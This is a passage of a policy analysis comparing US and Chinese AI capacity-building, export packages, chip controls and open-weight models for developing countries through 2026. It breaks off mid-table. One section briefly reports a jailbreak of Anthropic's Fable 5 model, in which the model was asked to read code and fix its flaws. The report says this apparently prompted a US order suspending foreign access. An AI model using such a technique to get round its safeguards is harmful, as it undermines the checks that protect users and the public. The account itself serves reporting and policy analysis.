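China and Zambia co-hosted a UN meeting on AI capacity-building on 25 September to help states understand AI and share its benefits, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. At the meeting, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Its five aims covered infrastructure, industrial uses, skills, data and safety, and it listed ten actions that China would take. The most concrete action was a promise to hold ten training programmes or seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Governments could check whether China had kept this promise, which they could not do for most of the 2023 initiative. But a seminar counts towards the ten even if it only promotes AI models and doesn't teach officials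 how to test them.

The next step was a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal set of countries that meets to promote a cause and has no power to make rules.

China and 27 other states submitted the draft of the July resolution in June 2024, before this group existed, so the group cannot have tabled it, contrary to Basu's account. The group first met on 3 December, and *China strives to facilitate global sharing of benefits from AI development* (He, 2024), in the *People's Daily*, describes that meeting as its official establishment. UN Web TV's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* presents the meeting as a follow-up to the resolution, the Compact and China's action plan. The order of events matters for judging participation, because a text written together by a standing group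 of 80 countries would have been evidence of real joint authorship.

Representatives of more than 80 countries besides the two co-chairs attended the first meeting, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. The countries included Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Pakistan, but also the United States, Britain and France. The figure of 80 counts attendance, not membership, and some diplomats may have come mainly to see what China was doing.

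The group met again on 6 May 2025 at UN headquarters, with more than 100 representatives of over 70 countries and international organizations attending, according to the organizers' account, the China Association for Science and Technology's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation, Co-sponsored by China and Zambia* (2025). Another meeting, on 5 May 2026, drew more than 120 representatives. A Chinese vice-minister of science and technology and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, spoke there, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). The two attendance figures count different things, so they cannot be used to tell whether the group grew, but they show that China could still bring together a large part of the UN's membership in May 2026.

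Alongside the meetings in New York, China ran workshops at home. China Daily (2025) reported on the second workshop, held at Tsinghua University in Beijing in May 2025. Zambia's ambassador to the UN, Chola Milambo, praised China's willingness to share its expertise and urged other developing countries to join the effort.

Milambo's support carries some weight because Zambia was hardly dependent on China in this field. It had sponsored the American draft from the beginning and negotiated the Compact alongside Sweden. Zambia used every forum open to it, and co-chairing the group gave it a more prominent role in AI diplomacy than most countries of its size have. It is harder to judge from the outside whether the co-chair could put a subject that China disliked on the agenda.

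### America's partnership with eight companies

On 23 September 2024, two days before China's announcement, U.S. Secretary of State Antony Blinken launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The State Department and the companies together promised more than $100 million for computing power, training and local datasets in developing countries. The U.S. Department of State's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024) gives the terms.

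| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $10 million in credits for its cloud services |
| Anthropic | Up to $1 million in access to its Claude models for government projects |
| Google | $10 million for the partnership's aims, from larger funds for AI training and development |
| IBM | Up to $45 million in expertise and technology for environmental projects by the end of 2028 |
| Meta | More than $10 million over 2024 and 2025 for open-source AI, including grants, training and advertising credits |
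| Microsoft | More than $12 billion over 2024 and 2025 for data centres, connectivity and training in the Global South |
| Nvidia | $10 million a year for training developers and IT staff |
| OpenAI | An initial $1 million in credits for its models, with training and guidance |

The headline figure leaves out Microsoft's investment, which was more than a hundred times as large. The company would expect to earn that investment back from customers. The other seven pledges total about $87 million, counting only one year of Nvidia's. Some of that was not new money. IBM, for instance, counted an extension of an existing sustainability programme.

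Unlike cash, credits let a clinic or a start-up use a company's paid service for free until the credits run out. This helps where computing power is unaffordable, but a clinic that has come to rely on the service must then pay or switch. The U.S. Department of State was open about the commercial motive in a bulletin on the partnership, which called inclusive AI "not an act of generosity" but a matter of national interest, and of the interests of American firms and investors.

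Blinken also announced that the department intended to provide $10 million towards the partnership's goals, if funds were available, and planned another $23 million for related work. More than half of the $23 million was for programmes that use AI to promote democracy, human rights and labour rights. About $5 million was for exchanges and over $3 million for identifying false information and online hate. The clearest help for governments that wanted to regulate AI was a $1.2 million project on policy frameworks in the Organization of American States, which covers the Western Hemisphere. USAID, the American development agency, was to receive $1.3 million for its work on responsible AI.

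A separate American project was closer to a safety regime. In San Francisco in November 2024, the State and Commerce Departments launched a network of AI safety institutes to collaborate on the science of testing. Kenya and Singapore were the only members from the Global South, so the network did little to broaden the group of countries that had formed at Bletchley.

### After January 2025

The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI was still inviting expressions of interest when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Its flyer gave a deadline of 31 January. Trump ordered a 90-day review of foreign aid on his first day, and a stop-work order then froze payments even for projects already under way, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025).

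By March the administration had cancelled 86% of USAID's awards and 41% of the State Department's, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025). It had cancelled 97% of awards for democracy, human rights, governance and peacebuilding. Most of the $23 million that Blinken had planned was for this kind of work. The plan also needed Congress's cooperation, so recipients had no claim to the money.

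The administration does not seem to have formally ended the partnership. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described its status as "unclear" and found that the State Department's Global AI Research Agenda, which Blinken had released on the same day, was no longer in operation. The cuts would not necessarily have stopped the companies' pledges, which did not depend on aid budgets and were backed by some programmes older than the partnership. Developing countries lost the government's part of the offer, including most of the money for uses of AI that companies had little reason to sell.

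## 2025 to 2026: The United States moves from chip quotas to export packages

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration set quotas on the number of advanced AI chips that most of the world could buy. The Commerce Department issued the quotas in a regulation that became known as the AI diffusion rule. The Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later and has since promoted ready-made packages of American AI abroad.

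### Three groups of countries

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 allies in the most favoured group and about 120 countries in the middle one.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea | Almost unrestricted |
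| Middle group | India, Mexico, Switzerland | Up to a quota |
| Countries under an American arms embargo | China, Iran, Russia | None |

None of the 18 allies belongs to the Group of 77. Most developing countries were in the middle group, and the rest were under an embargo.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, explained the quotas for the middle group. They counted in H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of AI computing power:

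- A company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.
- A country could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington.
- A large cloud provider that met strict security standards could go beyond the national quota. But it could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and no more than 25% in the whole group. A provider with a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 in Indonesia.

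For most developing countries these quotas were generous, since most data centres have far fewer than 50,000 such chips. India was the main exception and would probably have reached its limit quickly. The rule did more damage diplomatically, because it did not mention any way for a country to move from the middle group to the favoured one. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought a clear path upwards would reduce the perception that Washington meant to exclude the Global South permanently. They also proposed cutting the licence-free allowance to about 300 chips, because a buyer could collect large numbers by setting up several shell companies.

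The Commerce Department rescinded the chip quota rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had given them 120 days to comply, according to its page on the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the department said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed diplomatic relations, and promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" instead. India and Mexico were among the countries freed from the quotas, according to Crouse (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden’s AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains*. "Inclusive" here meant that more countries could buy chips, but the department did not offer them any part in deciding the rules.

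The repeal made American policy less predictable, because under the rule a government could look up its quota in a published document. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that if Washington bargained with each country separately, it would have to negotiate dozens of deals with too few officials. The Biden administration had needed months to help arrange a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The repeal also weakened American control over the chips. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, found that it had helped leading Chinese AI companies use billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips through cloud services.

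### From executive order to menu

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the plan called on the Commerce and State Departments to work with industry on full-stack export packages for allies. On 23 July, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for these packages, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

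The Commerce Department announced the American AI Exports Program on 21 October. It asked companies for comments before inviting proposals, and gave them more time to comment at their request, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*. In March 2026, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. The call for proposals opened on 1 April and closed on 30 June.

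Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a senior Commerce Department official, said this was three times the department's estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But former Commerce officials told Politico that it was far fewer than expected, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi. Neither claim can be checked without an estimate published before the deadline.

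On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 consortia, each led by an American "anchor" company that deals with the government. Several of the 19 anchors lead more than one consortium. The anchors include IBM, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). By then the department was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence".

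These 33 are "pre-set" consortia, which offer a standing package to any suitable buyer. On 30 November the department opened a second, "on-demand" route for groups that form around a particular deal. They need to supply only the layers the deal requires. This route is much better suited to a government that already has a data centre and wants only a crop-disease application.

### What a package contains and what selection brings

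The department published its rules for pre-set consortia in a call for proposals (Federal Register, 2026). A consortium must be able to supply all five layers of the AI stack, but a buyer doesn't have to take all of them.

| Layer | Contents | Who may supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networks and cloud services | Normally an American main supplier, with at least 51% of the hardware's value made in the United States |
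| Data | Tools for collecting, cleaning and labelling data | Companies from most countries |
| Models | General or specialized AI models | Normally an owner that is at least 51% American |
| Security | Protection for models, data and equipment | Companies from most countries |
| Applications | Products for uses such as health care, farming or tax collection | Companies from most countries |

The 51% threshold for hardware is a presumption, so the department may still accept a package that falls short. The exclusion of China is much firmer. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in or controlled from a "country of concern", a category that includes China. Chinese open-weight models are also barred, but those from elsewhere can qualify if an American company installs, adapts and supports them.

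Companies from developing countries can join a consortium, provide local support or supply data tools and applications. They can be the main supplier of hardware or models only in exceptional cases, as "National Champion Enterprises", and only in their home country. The department could approve a Brazilian model for a package sold in Brazil, for example, but not for one sold in Angola. This limits how much the programme could help a developing country become an AI exporter.

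A selected consortium gets a place on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign buyers. It may also get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of its export licence applications and priority when officials refer projects to federal lenders. The department does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale, and it can support a rival consortium for the same contract. It does not pay companies' application costs.

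The department chooses packages by deciding whether they serve the American national interest. It considers four factors but has no scoring formula and no limit on the number of packages. GPPi warned that this much discretion leaves room for cronyism.

### "Trusted" buyers and safety conditions

American officials describe the programme's foreign partners in several ways. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, says that exports would strengthen ties with "allies" and maintain American "technological dominance". The government's *AI Action Plan* page describes a race for "global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. William Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary in charge of the programme, spoke of exporting to "allies" in the International Trade Administration's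 *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). In a later release from the agency, he referred to "trusted partners" and to AI infrastructure built on American "technology, standards, and values".

*AI Consortia*, the U.S. Department of Commerce's web page for the programme, also promises help to "trusted foreign buyers". Neither that page nor the call for proposals explains how a buyer becomes trusted. A country such as Ghana, which is not a treaty ally of the United States and also buys Chinese technology, can't tell from these texts whether it would count as trusted.

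The call does not use the word "sovereignty", but outside experts do in their advice, knowing that many buyers care about it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, told the department that talk of "dominance" might put off foreign customers, and recommended letting companies explain what problems their products solve. GPPi saw a similar contrast with Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain grouping, whose language it considered closer to partnership.

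The conditions in the call that come closest to safety requirements are these:

- Applicants had to describe how they would protect privacy and secure their software and AI systems. They also had to name the American cybersecurity standards, or comparable ones, that they would follow.
- They had to identify products, destinations and uses that might fall under export controls, and explain how they would comply.
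- In choosing packages, the department would consider national security risks, including the risks from likely users and uses, and the quality of the cybersecurity design.

These conditions mostly aim to keep intruders out of the systems and the technology away from American adversaries. They do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, report accidents or keep a human in charge of important decisions. The United States had led a UN resolution in March 2024 that called on all governments to promote such measures.

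The models in the packages may still have been tested. Anthropic, for example, worked with the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute on weeks of tests before it released its Fable 5 model in June 2026. But the call gives buyers no right to see test results. IFP had proposed that the packages include hardware and software to let foreign governments evaluate American models themselves, which would have been the most useful kind of capacity-building for safety. The department made training and capacity-building optional and did not mention evaluation tools.

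### Whom the programme suits

Winter-Levy and Tawil made the most detailed criticism of the call in Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026). They expected the government mostly to take credit for deals that companies would have made anyway. The first project officials marketed as part of the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally with a sophisticated technology industry and existing American suppliers. The department named no priority countries, and left companies to choose their markets and explain why these mattered to the United States. Winter-Levy and Tawil thought it should focus on large countries at risk of becoming dependent on Chinese technology.

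They also objected that foreign governments had little say in what the packages contained. Under their alternative, a partner government would describe its needs, American officials would turn these into a specification, and the partner would choose among competing American bids. This would give buyers some influence over what they bought, but not over the rules for AI.

IFP's main concern was that packages under the executive order seemed to be planned on the scale of whole data centres, which would exclude many developing countries that need something smaller. It cited as a warning a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 had planned in Kenya, which had reportedly stalled. IFP wanted smaller packages, with public money going first to contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. It advised against subsidizing sales in the Gulf, where American companies were already doing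 well.

Rich buyers are getting attention. In November 2026 the United States agreed to allow exports to Qatar of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Qatar belongs to the Group of 77, so the deal counts as American trade with the Global South, but it does little for poorer members such as Chad or Malawi. The agreement was between governments, so it isn't direct evidence of who will buy the 33 packages.

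The administration's case rests largely on competition with China. Fogel called the contest "a race America has to win" and treated the number of applications as a sign of strong industry interest. Kimmitt also promised well-paid American jobs. Winter-Levy and Tawil accept much of the strategic argument. Chinese companies can combine less advanced chips with other equipment and state support, and an American package could suit customers who lack the experience to assemble a system from separate suppliers. They also recognize a problem that better design would not fully solve. The deals that most need government help often have the weakest business case, and governments most want to hedge in the markets where China competes hardest.

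The on-demand route answers part of the criticism, since a buyer no longer has to find a consortium that can supply everything. It is too early to say whether poorer countries will benefit. The programme should be judged on completed sales and use, and there has been hardly any time for either since 33 packages were selected less than a month ago.

### How a poor country would buy a package

Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to book appointments and track medicine supplies. One available package comes from Salesforce, an American business software company. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), the package runs on Salesforce's cloud system, which uses American infrastructure. A product called Informatica manages the data, and the agents use models from Salesforce and other companies.

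The ministry would probably hear about the package from an American commercial diplomat, if one is posted nearby. The International Trade Administration works in 80 markets, so many countries have no office. According to IANS, officials were already worried in July 2026 that the Commerce and State Departments had too few staff for the work.

The ministry would pay, most likely through a subscription. Applicants could request loans, guarantees, investment, insurance, feasibility studies and "other forms of assistance", but the list does not specifically include grants for a buyer's running costs. A loan guarantee could make borrowing cheaper, but the ministry would still owe the money. Political risk insurance would protect the company or its investors, for instance if war or expropriation destroyed the value of their investment.

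Even loans may be hard to get. IFP calculated that the two main American lenders, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, together had about $305 billion to provide over six years for everything they finance, including roads and power plants. That is less than half of the $650 billion that the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest in AI in 2026 alone. The Export-Import Bank's leaders had suggested that all of its remaining $100 billion might go to energy and critical minerals. A hospital booking system in Malawi would compete with far larger projects for the rest.

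In this package, Salesforce and its infrastructure suppliers would run the data centre. Applicants had to tell the department who would build, own and operate each package, but a buyer would need to settle these points in its own contract. A cloud service is probably the sensible choice for a ministry with few engineers, because it is quick to set up and does not require Malawi to find power for its own data centre.

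A foreign cloud service also means that patient records may leave the country, which local law may forbid. IFP suggested data centres inside the buyer's country and confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even during processing. These measures would make the records more private, but they would add to the cost and would not stop the operator from ending the service.

Several parties could switch the system off. The ministry could stop using it, and Salesforce could suspend it, for example over unpaid bills. A company whose model the agents depend on could withdraw that model. The American government could order any of these companies to stop serving foreign customers.

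IFP regarded this control as an advantage because American companies that run the equipment can check who their customers are, watch for misuse and "revoke access if necessary". They can't do this with a chip that has been sold and shipped. There is a good safety argument for such control, since somebody should be able to stop a criminal group from using a dangerous model. But it can also be used to cut off a foreign hospital that has done nothing wrong and has no say in American policy.

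The ministry could reduce its exposure by asking for an open-weight model hosted on machines in Malawi, if it had the staff to run one. The call allows this as long as the model is not Chinese.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

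Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that many customers share the same cloud service, so separating them by nationality would have been impractical. Stanciuc adds that, by several accounts, the order was the first American export control on specific AI models rather than on chips or other hardware.

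The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). Access returned the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

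A jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, seems to have prompted the order. Most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. The company said that the letter gave no details and that officials had described only one narrow technique, which involved asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that the technique exposed a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

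The immediate harm to developing countries was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, Anthropic had given few customers access to Mythos 5, and its older models kept working. But the order did not distinguish allies from adversaries, or legitimate users such as clinics from criminals. A data centre in Malawi would not have kept the models available to Malawians, because the order restricted access by the user's nationality, not the location of the machines.

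As a safety measure, the order had some merit, because the government acted within days on a possible danger from a frontier model, which few other governments could have done. The process is harder to defend, because the government published no standard that the model had failed and foreign users had no way to challenge the decision. Only ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order for voluntary government checks on the most advanced models before release, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear legal process based on technical facts.

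There is reason to expect more reversals of this kind. Bloomfield and Gordon argue that American controls were steadier in the Cold War because technology companies depended on the government. In 1960 the government paid for 65% of American research and development, but by 2024 its share was 19%. Companies now need the sales that export controls block, so they press the government to loosen the controls, and policy swings back and forth. Bloomfield and Gordon propose stricter controls combined with tax credits for the companies affected. That would make American supply more predictable for foreign buyers, but could also reduce it.

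India, which the diffusion rule had placed in the middle group, was hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because Washington had moved away from rules-based export controls, according to an article summary on Just Security. GPPi expected any American administration to keep using access to advanced AI as both a reward and a threat as long as American labs stayed ahead.

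## 2025 to 2026: China's action plan, open models and training places

On 26 July 2025, three days after President Trump signed the order for American export packages, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan recommends joint action by governments, companies and researchers, but offers no products. Chinese companies provide those by selling cloud services abroad and releasing models that anyone can download.

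### The thirteen points

The official English text of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has thirteen points. Most use the phrase "we need to", and several serve more than one purpose.

| Subject | Points | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 2, 4, 5, 6, 12 | Fewer technology barriers, more data centres and clean power, open-source communities, shared datasets, joint laboratories and training |
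| Standards | 4, 7, 8, 10 | A unified system of standards for computing power, standards for energy and water use, work through international standards bodies, better data-protection standards |
| Safety | 5, 9, 10, 12 | Safety guidelines for open-source communities, regular checks on AI in public services, risk testing and emergency response, mutual recognition of safety assessments |

The other four points cover cooperation in general, industrial uses, the Global Digital Compact, and dialogue among companies and researchers.

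The plan is more concrete than the 2023 initiative, mainly because China named institutions and forms of help. In 2023 China offered to discuss a future UN institution. In the plan, it backed the early operation of the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI, although the Compact had already committed governments to both. It also named three standards bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The standards for energy and water use were new, and they partly address the complaint that the initiative ignored the data centres disturbing places like Cerrillos.

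The most practical addition on safety is mutual recognition of test results. Kenya, for example, could accept a Chinese test report on a medical model instead of repeating the test. That would save money, but a country without a laboratory could not check the report. China still gave no risk levels, deadlines or budget, and the plan does not mention catastrophic harm.

The English text of the action plan contains almost none of the earlier grievances. China "opposes" nothing in it, and only a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" recalls the attack on American chip controls. But at the same conference in July 2026, Xi again urged countries to oppose "overstretching" the idea of national security in AI, according to Fortune (2026).

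In 2023 China called for open sharing without an exception for dangerous technology. Point 5 of its 2025 action plan called for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, but didn't say who would decide what was sensitive. Fifteen months later, China's commerce ministry proposed an answer to that question.

### Models, clouds and bundles

China's best-known open-weight models come from three companies. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family, which ranges from models small enough for a laptop to some of the largest. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that these models have gained users abroad because of their low prices and improving abilities.

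The licences are often generous. DeepSeek released the full weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. But in *China is rewriting the rules of open-source software*, an article on a South African technology site, Tong (2026) warned that Chinese licences can carry conditions users may not expect. For instance, Moonshot's licence for its earlier Kimi K2 requires companies with very large products to display the model's name.

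A government that wants a finished system can buy several layers of it from one Chinese supplier. Huawei makes Ascend AI chips, runs cloud data centres in countries including Egypt, South Africa and Thailand, and offers DeepSeek's models through its cloud. Alibaba sells access to its Qwen models through a cloud business with data centres in countries including Indonesia, Malaysia and Mexico. These bundles resemble the American packages, although China has no public list of approved consortia.

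In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026 and a DeepSeek model. Bloomberg reported that Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later without explanation. The week before the announcement, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips could breach American export rules. Chinese hardware may therefore spare a buyer from American licensing but still leave it exposed to American pressure.

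### Cooperation centres and 5,000 places

China's government adds institutions and training to what the companies sell. In October 2024 Xi told a BRICS summit that China had recently opened an AI development and cooperation centre for the group of large emerging economies, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa. China also has a joint AI centre with Laos. In July 2026 Xi promised AI application cooperation centres with six groups: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC).

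These groupings overlap a good deal. Egypt belongs to three, so it may have three centres to choose from, while most Pacific island states belong to none. The centres' usefulness will also depend on their staff, equipment and budgets, for which Xi's announcement gave no figures.

Xi also offered to give 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for early weather warnings, which could save lives in countries with few forecasters. It is easy to check whether a country's meteorological office has the tool.

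The programmes around the centres are mostly about using AI. In September 2025 China proposed an AI+ International Cooperation Initiative at the UN. The Belt and Road News Network lists its five priorities as public well-being, technological advancement, industrial application, cultural prosperity and talent, which do not include safety. In July 2026 China's economic planning agency published ten case studies of AI cooperation abroad, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Official case studies like these can show that projects exist, but not how typical they are or how many failed.

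Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to Yicai's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). The Group of 77 counts 133 members besides China, so an even division would give each about seven or eight places a year, or roughly 38 by 2031.

Seven or eight people could make a real difference to a small regulator if they were engineers who spent months learning to test models, but would make much less if each attended a week of presentations. China has also not promised to divide the places evenly. Xi presented the help as a way of preventing "new historical injustice in AI", in the translation published by Renmin University of China (2026), but 1,000 places a year for most of the world's population is very little for that aim.

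### Who uses Chinese models

Researchers have drawn on web visits, data from people's devices, developers' paid traffic and downloads to estimate the use of Chinese models. The estimates below all cover 2025 or earlier, before DeepSeek released V4-Pro.

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), a report by the American research organization RAND, counts visits from 135 countries to the websites of American and Chinese AI models. The Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1. The gains were largest in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China, but American services kept the great majority of visits. The count leaves out use through phone apps and other companies' products.

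In *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of AI use country by country. It adjusted anonymized data collected by its own software for differences in devices, internet access and population.

| Region | Estimated DeepSeek share in selected countries |
|---|---|
| Africa | 11% to 14% in Ethiopia, Niger, Uganda and Zimbabwe |
| Middle East | About a quarter in Iran and Syria |
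| Latin America and the Caribbean | 49% in Cuba |

Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times the level in other regions. It attributed this to the free chatbot and to DeepSeek's partnerships with companies such as Huawei. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, but the pattern is plausible. The Cuban, Iranian and Syrian figures are weak evidence of preference, because the main American services were not available there. The African figures are better evidence, but they are shares of AI users, not of the whole population. If one Ugandan in ten used AI and 12% of those used DeepSeek, little more than 1% of the population would be using DeepSeek.

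OpenRouter is a marketplace through which programmers send paid requests to hundreds of models. Its *State of AI* (2025), written with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covered 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of weekly traffic over a year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. What developers pay for is better evidence of their preferences than what they say they like. But Africa and South America together produced less than 2% of the traffic, so the figures are almost no guide to developers there.

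*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. In the year to August 2025, models from Chinese developers made up about 17% of downloads, slightly more than those from American developers. This share is worldwide and does not show where the models ended up.

Downloads are the weakest evidence of the four because they can overstate or understate how much a model is used. An automated system may fetch the same model every time an engineer restarts it, adding hundreds of downloads for a single product. A student may download a model, try it once and delete it. But one copy on a ministry's server could serve a million citizens.

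Using a country's AI models does not amount to supporting it politically. A start-up in Nairobi can choose Qwen because it is cheap, without asking the Kenyan foreign ministry or caring who governs AI. Similarly, nobody took Chinese companies' use of American technology as support for Washington. Many Chinese laboratories first built their models on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

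### How far open weights free a user

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, who immediately lost access to two models. Neither Beijing nor DeepSeek could cut off a hospital in Lusaka that runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its own machines.

Most people who use DeepSeek do not have this protection, because they use its website or app, which sends their requests to the company's servers, as with a closed American model. The web-visit and chatbot figures therefore mostly measure use that a supplier could end.

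Running a large model independently takes expensive hardware. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which fill 1,600 gigabytes at one byte each. The hospital would need at least 20 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut this to ten, possibly with some loss of quality. A smaller model needs far less hardware and may be good enough for booking appointments or sorting records.

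The hospital could rent the chips from a cloud company instead. It could move the model to another cloud if the first one raised its prices, which a customer of a closed model usually cannot do. So open weights reduce the user's dependence on the developer, but the user still depends on the chip supplier, which for the best chips is usually Nvidia.

Chinese models also come with Chinese political restrictions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies were shorter and more often inaccurate.

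This would hardly affect an application that identifies crop diseases. It could matter a good deal to a newspaper in Colombo that asks a model to summarize the debate over Chinese loans, because readers may find an omission harder to notice than a refusal.

Open weights offer a partial remedy for censorship in Chinese models because users can retrain the model, which they cannot do with a closed one. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects censored in China, and anyone could download it. But few newspapers or ministries have the engineers, computing power and list of censored subjects that Perplexity had.

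### The draft controls of October 2026

From June 2026, Chinese officials discussed limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced open and closed models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The commerce ministry led the talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). Reuters reported in July that the talks covered unreleased models, according to AsiaOne. Companies warned regulators that tighter controls would reduce adoption abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

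The proposal that followed on 16 October was milder than the toughest of these options. In Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of prohibited and restricted exports. They took comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance and state the recipient, country and intended use.

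Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the draft thresholds for large models. The restrictions would apply to the core technology of a model that meets any one of these:

- its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is within the limit but ranks in the top ten. The exemption for technology that is already public covers the open versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. The draft also restricts AI agents above certain skill levels, such as the ability to plan tasks of 20 or more steps with high accuracy.

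The practical effect depends on how the technology leaves China. This table follows the explanation China's commerce ministry gave on the day of the announcement.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
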